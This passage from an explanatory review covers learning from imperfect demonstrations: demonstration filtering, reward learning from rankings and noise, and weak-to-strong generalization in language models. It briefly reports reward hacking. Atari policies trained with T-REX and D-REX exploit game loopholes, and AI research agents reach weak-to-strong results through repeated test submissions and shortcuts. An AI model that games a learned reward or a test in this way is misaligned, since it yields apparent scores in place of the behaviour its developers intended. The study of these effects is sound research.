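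The audit used one simple task and three training runs per condition, and success rates after filtering subtle defects varied by up to 20 points between runs. Bedi also chose early release partly because action statistics would not reveal it, so the audit can't show how often real operators make such errors. It does show that a score can look excellent on one kind of defect and be useless on another.

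A second audit from the same month, Bedi's *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), used a more realistic simulator. Early release spoiled 64 of the 80 demonstrations, so a policy trained on all 80 succeeded only 3% of the time. Filtering with the metric that best detected defective demonstrations, with a detection score of 0.80, raised success only to 13%, while filtering with another that scored 0.64 raised it to 90%. The 90% result is surprising because every filter kept 60 demonstrations, at least 44 of them defective. It needs repeating, but it is further evidence that developers should judge a filter by the policy it produces.

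### What deletion costs

Unusual demonstrations often look like bad ones. If only five of 300 demonstrations start with the nut in an awkward corner, those five probably take longer than the rest, so a filter that keeps the shortest half may delete them all. In the commuter's log, a filter that keeps only short trips could delete both school runs.

Selecting demonstrations for variety does not reliably improve the policy. When Xu and colleagues used one diversity score to select 75 demonstrations of the Square task, 51 came from inexperienced operators and two from experienced ones. The policy trained on these demonstrations succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 60 to 62% for policies trained on three random selections of the same size.

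Filters for smoothness can also remove useful recoveries, because a correction makes the path less smooth. Bassi illustrates this with an artificial demonstration in which the arm lifts, shifts sideways and tries again before grasping. TED ranked it below the same movement without the correction. Sojib and colleagues recognise the value of recoveries in non-expert data, and intend their score to remove only demonstrations that stray too far.

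A filter can also remove a legitimate way of doing a task. Agia and colleagues recorded people tucking a recycling bin under a shelf, either by sliding it or by lifting it. Sliding was twice as common and looked more consistent, so the lifting demonstrations wrongly received low scores for general quality. When the researchers changed how the bin's weight was distributed, sliding became unreliable, and the original policy, which always slid the bin, failed every time. After they selected demonstrations based on the robot's own failures, the policy lifted more often and succeeded in 84 to 88% of attempts.

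Chen and colleagues accept that their filter narrows the range of states a policy is trained on. They recommend it for the final stage of training on a particular task, after training on more varied data.

### Reweighting, or recording again

A noisy demonstration still contains information, so giving it less weight can be better than deleting it. Suppose a policy estimates the right action in one state by averaging N recorded actions whose errors average to zero. Half have an error variance of 1 and the other half a variance of v. The variance of the estimate is then

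- (1 + v)/(2N) with all the data and equal weights;
- 2/N with the noisier half deleted;
- 2/(N(1 + 1/v)) with each action weighted by one over its variance.

Deletion beats equal weights only if v is greater than 3. If the developers know the variances, weighting beats both whenever v is greater than 1.

The decision is different when errors share a direction. If some demonstrations release the object early, giving them any weight pulls the policy towards releasing it early. Reducing the weight of wrong demonstrations was not enough in Wei and colleagues' sorting task. Developers should delete such errors, or use those demonstrations only for the parts of the task they show correctly. On Square, Chen and colleagues found that deleting segments worked nearly as well as deleting whole demonstrations, with success rates of 93.4% and 94.4%. *SynIL* (2026) argues for scoring every step without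 eliminating any. *X-Diffusion* used human demonstrations instead of deleting them, even though about half failed when the robot replayed them.

Kulkarni and colleagues also tried weighting demonstrations by smoothness, using exp(−λq), where q is a demonstration's roughness and λ sets how quickly the weight falls as roughness increases. They added this weight to an existing program that decides how much to train on each of seven datasets, and the program produced a similar allocation. They did not report whether the resulting policies improved.

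Recording new demonstrations makes more sense than filtering when good behaviour is rare or missing, because filtering can't add it. It also helps when poor quality has a cause that developers can fix. Kulkarni and colleagues found that people moved a robot most smoothly by guiding its arm by hand, less smoothly with virtual-reality controllers and least smoothly with a 3D mouse. The success of the trained policies followed the same order, so a team whose 3D-mouse recordings all score badly may do better to change the device than to delete the recordings.

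A filter can also improve the instructions for the next recordings, for example by showing that operators should approach the strawberry from the side. But new data isn't always available. The older adults who taught the robot to open a microwave stopped when they were tired, after 15 to 20 demonstrations each. Teams that can record more should ask for consistent execution but allow more than one strategy, since demonstrations that all used sliding would have been useless once the bin's weight shifted.

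## Can a learner do better than the people who demonstrated?

Filtering can leave a learner with the best recorded demonstrations, but it can't supply better ones. To search for behaviour better than any it was shown, the learner needs an estimate of what made the good demonstrations good.

Matching the demonstrators' feature averages does not let a learner outperform them, because it also matches their average reward. Syed and Schapire (2007) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee therefore keeps the learner's performance close to the demonstrator's even when the demonstrator does badly.

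A learner with a learned reward can do better than its demonstrators because a planner can use the reward to score routes that no one has driven. But the planner picks the route with the highest estimate, which may be high because the route is good or because its reward was overestimated. Suppose all the routes are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 too high on average with 10 routes and about 2.5 too high with 100, so a wider search makes the problem worse.

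### How accurate must the reward be?

Let e be the largest error in the learned reward for any single state, and let γ be the discount factor, which shrinks the value of a reward for each step of delay. Over a long task, the errors can add up to e/(1 − γ). If the planner finds the policy with the highest estimated total, then

true total of the chosen policy
≥ its estimated total − e/(1 − γ)
≥ estimated total of the truly best policy − e/(1 − γ)
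≥ true total of the best policy − 2e/(1 − γ).

The learner is therefore sure to beat the demonstrators if they fall short of the best policy by more than 2e/(1 − γ), so poor demonstrators are easier to beat than good ones. With γ = 0.99, the shortfall has to exceed 200 times the error in a single state. The condition is hard to check because e covers every state, including those that no demonstration reached. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove a similar condition, with an extra term for the gap in feature counts between the learned policy and the best one.

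### Knowing which features are good

Syed and Schapire found a way to improve on a demonstrator without estimating the reward accurately. They assume that developers know whether each feature is good or bad, but not how much it matters. They reverse the sign of the bad features so that every weight is zero or positive, and scale the weights to add up to 1.

They then set up a game. The learner chooses a policy, or a random mixture of policies, and an imaginary opponent chooses the weights that make the learner look worst compared with the demonstrator. The value of the game is

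v = max over policies, min over weights of [w · (learner's feature averages − demonstrator's feature averages)].

This value is never negative. By a standard theorem of game theory, it stays the same if the opponent has to choose the weights first. The learner can then pick the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's.

The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner gains least. Suppose the commuter dislikes both travel time and turns. Compared with the commuter's own route, route A saves 10 minutes but adds 2 turns, while route B adds 2 minutes but saves 10 turns. Either could be worse than the commuter's route, depending on the weights. Choosing between them by a coin toss saves 4 minutes and 4 turns on average, so it is better on average for any nonnegative weights.

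The algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then reduces the weights most on the features where that policy did best compared with the demonstrator. It returns an equal mixture of all the policies it found. With enough rounds and demonstrations, the mixture's performance is, with high probability, at least

demonstrator's performance + v − ε,

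where ε is an error that developers can make small if the features describe the reward well. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of features. The method even works without demonstrations, in which case it finds the policy with the best worst-case reward.

The improvement comes entirely from knowing each feature's sign, meaning whether it is good or bad. If developers are unsure about a feature, they can include it twice, once with each sign, but then any gain on one copy is a loss on the other. If they do this for every feature, v is zero and the learner can only match the demonstrator. A collision is clearly bad, but the commuter's developers were trying to learn whether a motorway mile is good or bad.

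### Learning from a ranking

Ranking demonstrations can supply some of the information about the reward function that the demonstrations alone leave out. Castro and colleagues prove that even perfect demonstrations can leave large parts of that function undetermined. Suppose a driver has three roads to choose from and always takes the best one. The second is slightly slower, and the third leads into a flooded underpass. A reward of 1 for the best road and 0 for the other two explains every trip, but it treats the slower road and the flooded one as equally bad. Ranking a trip on the slower road above one through the underpass shows which of the two is better. Any strict ranking also rules out a reward of zero everywhere.

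Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used rankings to train a neural network. Their method, T-REX, minimises

loss = −Σ log [exp r(better) / (exp r(better) + exp r(worse))],

where the sum covers ranked pairs and r is the total reward that the network gives a trajectory. This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the learned reward. If people rank trips of 30, 40 and 50 minutes from best to worst, a reward of −1 per minute fits, and it also scores an undemonstrated 20-minute trip above all three.

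Twelve recordings give only 66 pairs, so T-REX trains on thousands of pairs of short excerpts. Some pairs have the wrong excerpt labeled as better, because a bad recording can contain a good moment. For most of the Atari games tested, the excerpt from the better recording also started no earlier than the other excerpt, which encouraged a reward that rises as the game progresses.

T-REX learned from demonstrations by partly trained programs, along with their true ranking. Its policies beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. The table also includes D-REX, a later method from the same group, which used different demonstrations.

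| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

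Both papers report the best of three training runs, chosen by the true score, which developers would not normally have. Their results therefore show what the methods could achieve more than what a developer should expect.

T-REX beat the best human demonstration in three of five games when it learned from correctly ranked recordings of novice human players. It also worked when the ranking contained some errors. In a simulated hopping task, it still performed well with about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. When paid workers ranked the Atari recordings from video, their rankings matched the true order on 63 to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

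### Making a ranking by adding noise

D-REX needs no human ranking. It clones the demonstrations, then runs the cloned policy many times with a share of its actions replaced by random ones, from 2% to 100% in the Atari games. It ranks runs with less noise above those with more, and trains a reward function on that ranking with T-REX's loss. The idea is that features that become rarer as noise increases are probably good, and features that are equally common at every noise level probably don't matter.

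D-REX assumes that the cloned policy is clearly better than random and gets worse as noise increases. In Brown and colleagues' tests, performance fell almost steadily with noise, and D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, including two with simulated robots.

This reasoning works for slips but not for consistent errors. If the commuter always brakes half a second late, so does the cloned policy, and adding random actions makes the late braking less regular. The ranking then associates late braking with good driving. D-REX can therefore learn to drive better than the commuter in other respects while still rewarding late braking.

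*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) identified another weakness in D-REX, which uses the order of the noise levels but ignores the distances between them. With three levels, its loss is lowest when the middle run's reward is halfway between the other two. Runs with 0%, 1% and 100% noise therefore get the same pattern of rewards as runs with 0%, 50% and 100%, although 1% noise may do almost no harm.

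Their method, SSRR, estimates how quickly performance falls. It first learns a rough reward and policy with an adversarial method related to GAIL, adding noise during training so that the reward also covers clumsy behaviour. It then runs the policy at different noise levels η, scores the runs with the rough reward and fits an S-shaped curve,

performance(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀.

Finally, it trains a new reward so that each run's total reward matches the curve at that run's noise level. Across ten simulated tasks, curves of this shape explained 99.6% of the variation in true performance on average, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption.

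| Simulated robot | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopping | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Four-legged | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

For both methods, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards best matched the true reward, so these results also depend on information developers would lack. They then taught a real robot arm a topspin table-tennis stroke from five weak demonstrations. The balls it returned traveled 32% faster than the demonstrator's, though the comparison counted only the robot's successful strokes. Like D-REX, SSRR can preserve a consistent error because its rough reward still comes from imitation.

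### Ruling out rewards with stated bounds

Rankings are awkward when people are good at different things, since neither of two drivers who each know a different shortcut is better overall. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead attach to each demonstrator k an upper bound εₖ on how far that person falls short of the best behaviour. A reward function r remains possible only if, for every demonstrator,

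(best achievable reward under r) − (demonstrator k's reward under r) ≤ εₖ.

Each person's demonstrations rule out some reward functions, and the feasible set contains those that remain after all the demonstrations are considered. Each reward function is nonnegative and its values sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, so that the bounds have a fixed scale.

Suppose there are only two routes, and let d, which lies between −1 and 1, be the motorway's reward minus the local route's. The commuter takes the motorway on 80% of days and loses at most 0.1 per trip on average compared with always taking the better route. If the motorway is better, the average loss is 0.2d, so d can be at most 0.5. If the local route is better, the average loss is −0.8d, so d must be at least −0.125.

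The neighbour takes the motorway on 60% of days, so a bound of 0.1 requires d to be between −0.167 and 0.25. The two drivers' ranges overlap from −0.125 to 0.25, so adding the less consistent driver narrows the set. If the neighbour's bound were 0.25 instead, adding the neighbour would exclude nothing new.

Kim and colleagues prove the general rule. A new demonstrator narrows the set exactly when some reward still in it would make that person's shortfall larger than the stated bound. In the example, the neighbour's largest possible shortfall is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so any bound below 0.2 helps. They also give a simpler sufficient condition,

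ε < (share of the new person's behaviour that is new) / (number of state-action pairs already seen).

If 30% of a driver's behaviour is new and earlier drivers covered 50 pairs, a bound below 0.006 is enough. The threshold is small partly because the rewards must add up to 1.

The feasible set always contains a reward that treats every action alike, so the developers still have to choose a reward from the set. Kim and colleagues pick the reward under which the average demonstrator outperforms a poor baseline policy by the most. If the baseline chooses routes at random, this method gives d = 0.25, and the robot takes the motorway.

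Poor demonstrators cannot outvote a good one in an intersection, as they can in an average. If many drivers with a bound of 1 always take local streets, their choices exclude nothing here. With enough of these drivers, a maximum entropy model would rate local streets as better, unless it treated their choices as completely random.

In one test, simulated demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each knew only one. The researchers measured how far the truly best behaviour scored below the highest-scoring behaviour under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this gap fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the feasible set, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a maximum entropy model. In another test, a small language model learned from five simulated demonstrators who could each use one of five arithmetic tools. The score it learned ranked the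 correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time, while the maximum entropy version averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

These results are strong for combining partial skills, but they rely on valid bounds. If the motorway's true advantage is 0.5, the neighbour loses 0.2 per trip, so a stated bound of 0.1 excludes the right answer. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while watching performance on validation data. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) offers a less strict algorithm, which lowers the weight of a reward under which the demonstrator falls short but does not exclude it.

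### A correct ranking can still give the wrong reward

Suppose people rank a drive at 50 miles per hour above one at 40, and one at 40 above one at 30. A reward that keeps rising with speed fits this ranking, and so does one that rises up to 60 and then falls. But a planner using the first reward would drive as fast as the car can go.

Kim and colleagues construct a case in which a learner given correct rankings misjudges even the behaviour it was shown. One demonstrator always takes the best of three actions, two almost always take the second best, and one takes the worst. The learner is told only that each of the first three demonstrators did better than the last. If the total reward is fixed, T-REX's loss is lowest when the second-best action gets all of it, because that action is on the winning side of more comparisons. Comparing the best demonstrator with the middle two would supply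 the missing information.

Extrapolation sometimes failed in the Atari tests. In Pong, T-REX's learned reward favoured long games that neither side won clearly. In Hero, T-REX's policy scored zero. Some of the successes are also suspect. T-REX's learned reward for Q*bert tracked the true score poorly, and the policy got its huge total by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration had shown. D-REX exploited a known loophole in the same game. Both policies happened to raise the official score, but someone who wanted the game played normally would count them as failures.

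Brown and colleagues tested whether their learned reward extrapolated by using it to score recordings much better than any demonstration. Developers who need a better policy usually have no such recordings. They can hold out their best few demonstrations, train on the rest and check whether the learned reward ranks the held-out ones highest, but a policy optimised for that reward may go much further beyond the training data than those demonstrations do.

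Another source of error is causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the real cause. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game where the coin is always on the right. Programs trained on it can learn to run right instead of to get the coin, and nothing in the training levels distinguishes the two goals. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that irrelevant features, errors in people's comparisons and missing information about the state can all make a learned reward worse. Optimising such a reward generally drove the policy into situations unlike those in the training data, and there its learned reward was high but its true reward was low.

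### Keeping optimisation in check

One remedy is to keep several rewards that fit the data and look for behaviour that does well under all of them. In the speed example, driving at 60 is better than driving at 50 under both rewards, but the two rewards score 90 differently. A cautious robot would choose 60, which still improves on every demonstration. Developers can approximate this by training several networks, though T-REX averaged its five networks, which does not penalise behaviour that they score differently. Training several networks also doesn't help if they all make the same mistake, as they might in CoinRun.

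Different cautious rules can lead a learner to different choices. In an example from *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018), the demonstrator's route earns 70 under one of two possible rewards, while another route earns at least 90 under both. A learner that must never do worse than the demonstrator has to reject this safer route because it earns slightly less than the demonstrator's under the other reward. Pure worst-case planning accepts it. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) objects that a worst-case method can plan for a reward that completely contradicts the demonstrations, and argues for considering how likely each reward is.

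Developers can also limit how far the policy departs from the data. Kim and colleagues describe a penalty δ on actions that no demonstrator took. They prove that any behaviour which spends a share m of its time on such actions must fall short of the best by at least

δm − (smallest stated bound).

If δ is five times the smallest bound, behaviour that is new more than a fifth of the time can't be optimal. This blocks many exploits, but it would also block an excellent new route. A stronger penalty therefore leaves less room to beat the demonstrators.

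Further human feedback can correct the reward for the behaviour that the policy reaches during optimisation. Brown and colleagues designed T-REX partly to avoid relying on such feedback, since an earlier method for Atari games needed thousands of human comparisons throughout training. They also describe a method that combined such comparisons with demonstrations and often did much worse than the demonstrator. Its loss function trained the learner to value the demonstrator's actions above all others, so the learner kept copying mistakes despite the extra feedback.

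Fewer comparisons may be enough if developers choose them well. Showing people one drive at 90 miles per hour could reveal whether that is too fast, while comparing more drives at 30 and 40 would not. In CoinRun, developers could move the coin to the left and ask people whether the program should still run right.

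## Does the same problem arise when language models learn from people?

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain the model to predict huge amounts of existing text. They then often give it prompts with example answers and train it to reproduce those answers. This second step, supervised fine-tuning, is behaviour cloning. The state is the prompt x plus the answer so far, the action is the next token, and the loss is

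loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

summed over the tokens yₜ of the example answers.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* that minimising this loss also minimises the relative entropy between the writers' answers and the model's. As in control tasks, a flexible model with enough data therefore gives each answer as often as the writers did. If 80 of 100 writers answer a tax question correctly and 20 repeat a popular misconception, the model repeats it 20% of the time. If half the writers use lists and half use paragraphs, the model copies that split too, although neither choice is a mistake.

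Some remedies from robotics can also be used with language models. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) applies ILEED's model of skill, which treats a person's choices as a mix of good ones and random guesses, to people who label text. On three sets of real labels from workers of mixed reliability, REALM beat the best competing method by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The researchers trained on labels from the most and least reliable workers, which gave REALM more to correct than an ordinary sample would. The method requires a fixed list of labels with one right answer, so it does not apply directly to essays or advice.

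### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

Small errors can compound in text as they do in driving. During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the preceding words of the example answer, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a worst case like the one for robots, in which the error bound for cloning grows with the square of the text's length.

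*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach much like Abbeel and Ng's. The model continues the example texts from several points and is trained to match the features of its continuations to those of the originals. On coding and translation, this method was more accurate than supervised fine-tuning and about as accurate as reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers.

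Unlike most robots, a language model knows a lot before it sees a demonstration. If pretraining has taught it some tax law, a few good examples may be enough to get it to use that knowledge, even if the examples contain errors. But prior knowledge can also make human examples harder to use. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that people's solutions may be much terser than the model's own reasoning, or written in a different style. Training on them can then lead the model to imitate them superficially without getting better at finding solutions.

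The goal is also less definite than a commuter's goal of reaching the office, because a good answer for an adult may be a poor one for a child. One question can have thousands of acceptable answers, so an answer is not necessarily wrong just because no writer gave it.

### A majority vote among chess players

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model that imitates a person can match them but never surpass them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows when this is true and when it is not. Suppose a model learns from several players who all face the same positions and contribute equally. If it imitates them perfectly, its move probabilities are the average of theirs, so its expected reward is also the average of theirs and can't exceed the best player's.

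That proof assumes the model draws its moves from the learned probabilities. Developers can change those probabilities by lowering the temperature τ, a setting that makes each probability p proportional to p^(1/τ). A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and near zero the model almost always picks its most probable move. For a single choice, a temperature of 0.2 has the same effect as five rounds of Sasaki and Yamashina's reweighting.

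Suppose three players each find the best move in some position 40% of the time and blunder 60% of the time. If each has a different favourite blunder, the model gives the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%. If they all favour the same blunder, that blunder gets 60%. Lowering the temperature has opposite effects in the two cases:

| Temperature | Best move, if the blunders differ | Best move, if the blunder is the same |
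|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 12% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Sampling at low temperature works like a vote in which the most common move wins, even without a majority. The resulting player can be better or worse than all the players it learned from, depending on whether their errors coincide. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) gives uncorrelated expert errors as the condition for improvement.

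Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on human games from the website Lichess. They trained small models to predict the next character in written records of games, without giving them the board or the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data, but the third did not surpass the players it was trained on.

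The improvement came mostly from a small share of positions. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weaker players often choose reasonable moves but occasionally blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

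Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players' errors are less varied. In positions common enough to measure, moves varied less in the games of players rated up to 1500 than in the other two sets. That is consistent with the theory, but the evidence comes from three models. The first two both levelled off near 1500, so that might instead be about as well as a small model can play without seeing the board.

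Voting is also harder when many answers are acceptable. Suppose 60% of writers answer a question correctly, in six equally common wordings, and 40% give the same wrong answer in the same words. A model that matches these frequencies gives each correct wording a probability of 10% and the wrong answer 40%, so its most probable answer is wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, lower temperatures did improve several language models' scores on a reading test, but that test asks for short answers based on a given passage. The researchers also stress that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

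### A strong model with a weak teacher

A model can also outperform its teacher because it already knows more. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training strong models on the answers of weaker ones. The weak model stood in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The strong model could learn the task the weak model was trying to do, or it could learn to predict the weak model's answers, including the wrong ones.

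They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling.

Students almost always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4-level student typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in ability. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

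Training for longer could make the student worse. On the language tasks, stopping when the student most often matched the correct answers recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Developers who have only the teacher's labels cannot tell when that happens. Stopping when the student best predicted the teacher's held-out labels gained only about 5 of those 15 points, because those labels, like held-out human demonstrations, contain the same kinds of error as the training data.

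Burns and colleagues' best remedy on the language tasks was a confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own answer. It can be written as

loss = (1 − α) × (loss on the teacher's answer) + α × (loss on the student's own preferred answer),

where α sets how much the student trusts itself. Suppose the teacher says "yes" and the student favours "no". With α = 0, the loss pushes the student all the way to "yes". With α = 0.6, the loss is lowest when "no" has a probability of 60%, so the student keeps its answer. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this loss raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did so mainly by making the student copy fewer of the teacher's mistakes. But it protects the student's own mistakes in the same way, and on some datasets it made little difference or lowered performance.

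Even without the confidence loss, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues caution that this may not hold for human teachers. Their students had not learned to imitate small language models during pretraining, but human errors may be easy to predict for a model trained on human writing. The students' training data also probably included examples of people doing similar tasks correctly, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out.

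### What later work found

Later theory supports the warning about overfitting. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the main limits come from the weak teacher and the training objective, and advises against training the student for too long. Other researchers have attributed the student's advantage to its greater capacity, regularisation or early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) removes all three factors by giving teacher and student the same kind of linear model and training the student to convergence. It then studies how the result depends on the number of examples the teacher labels. When the student has more features than the teacher, the student's size also matters.

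*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that models trained on labels from weak teachers still tend to do worse than models trained on correct answers. Confident but wrong labels are especially harmful when the new questions differ from the old ones. Keeping only the teacher's most confident labels would not remove these errors.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a later paper by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and recovered at most 23% of the gap. A team of nine AI agents then searched for better methods and recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and combines the teacher's label with the strong model's prediction. This resembles the methods that estimate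 a demonstrator's skill, except that the teacher's reliability varies from question to question.

The 97% result means that the strong model could do nearly as well without correct answers in its training data. Finding the method may still have required them, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn how much of the gap they had recovered. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another good one failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried the 78% method with a production model, the gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

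### Inferring a reward from example answers

Developers can also use example answers to infer a reward, then train the model to earn it. Li and colleagues use the maximum entropy model with the pretrained or previously fine-tuned model as its default:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Here π_ref is the default model, r is the reward of answer y, and β sets how close the new model stays to the default. A larger β gives the reward less influence, which is the opposite of the rationality coefficient's effect. The algorithm raises the reward of the example answers and lowers the reward of answers the model generates itself, until the two kinds of answer are hard to tell apart.

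Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with three possible answers that the default model considers equally likely, of which the data contain only the third. Fine-tuning gives the third answer a probability of 100%. If rewards must lie between 0 and R, their method gives it

e^(R/β) / (2 + e^(R/β)),

which is 79% when R/β = 2. The other answers keep about 11% each. This protection comes entirely from the limit on the reward. Without a limit, the best fit would again give the third answer all the probability.

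In another experiment, the models were trained only on answers that people had preferred to an alternative. On new pairs, the paper's methods gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, while ordinary fine-tuning did the opposite. The gains on general benchmarks were modest. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the average score over six benchmarks rose from 59.48 to 61.03. SPIN, an earlier method that also contrasts example answers with the model's own, reached 61.02.

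Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that ordinary fine-tuning already learns a reward implicitly. Adding a token to a text has a certain outcome, so the maximum causal entropy equations give

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the text after adding token a. The values V cancel along an answer, like the bonuses and penalties in the bridge example, except for a constant that depends on the prompt. The fine-tuned model's log-probabilities can therefore serve as a reward for each token. The method subtracts the log-probabilities of a version saved halfway through training, partly because the raw scores favour short answers. In one wage calculation, the resulting reward was low at the digit where the researchers had inserted an error. Further training on this reward improved on fine-tuning for four models. But a misconception that the model learned from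 its examples can earn a high reward too.

Other methods train a separate judge. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov start from expert answers without the reasoning behind them. The model writes its own reasoning and answer, and a critic judges which answer is the expert's or declares a tie. The model earns reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. Compared with the best competing methods that had no program to check answers, accuracy was 13.7 percentage points higher on a number puzzle and 8.2 higher on mathematics. The win rate against expert poems was 19.1 points higher. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) instead uses experts' written reasoning to infer a reward for reasoning steps.

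Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restrict the judge to eight features that people can inspect, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length. Their method, PARED, learns separate rewards for answers to adults and to children. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, excluding ties.

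| Training | 4,000 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

The learned reward worked best as a supplement to cloning when there were plenty of examples, but when there were few, it did better than cloning even on its own. Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the examples in this experiment, so the results do not show how well PARED handles human inconsistency.

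The critic and PARED's judge both reward answers for resembling the experts'. If the experts share a misconception, repeating it can make an answer look more like an expert's. An answer that is clearly better than the expert's can also lose reward, because the critic can identify which one the expert wrote.

### Corrections and new errors

A model that outperforms its teachers must disagree with some of their answers, but their examples alone do not show which disagreements are improvements. Suppose a teacher gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and a student disagrees with the teacher on 20 of the 100. The student gets 90 right if all 20 disagreements are on questions the teacher got wrong, but only 50 if they are all on questions the teacher got right. In both cases, the student scores 80% when tested against the teacher's answers.

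*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* says that one advantage of learned rewards is that a model can depart from the examples to follow the inferred intent. Such departures often correct errors in the examples. Burns and colleagues' student models nearly always outperformed their teachers, and the chess models improved by departing from the moves of the players they learned from.

There is also evidence that some departures make a model worse. Wiliński and colleagues trained a fine-tuned model further to maximise scores for helpfulness and harmlessness directly, without learning from the examples how to weigh the two scores. Its win rate fell from 79.0% to 73.8%. Wen and colleagues' agents sometimes found answers through shortcuts, such as noticing that the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem was often correct. A student that relied on this shortcut could beat its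 teacher on the test and then fail on problems where the most frequent answer is wrong.

In all these experiments, the researchers could tell improvements from new errors because they had correct answers, game results or a separate judge. Developers without such a check can ask experts to review only the disagreements, which in the example means 20 questions instead of 100. This works if the experts can recognise a better answer, even one they could not have written. If they share the teacher's misconception, they will mark the student's corrections as errors, and further training on their verdicts will remove the corrections.
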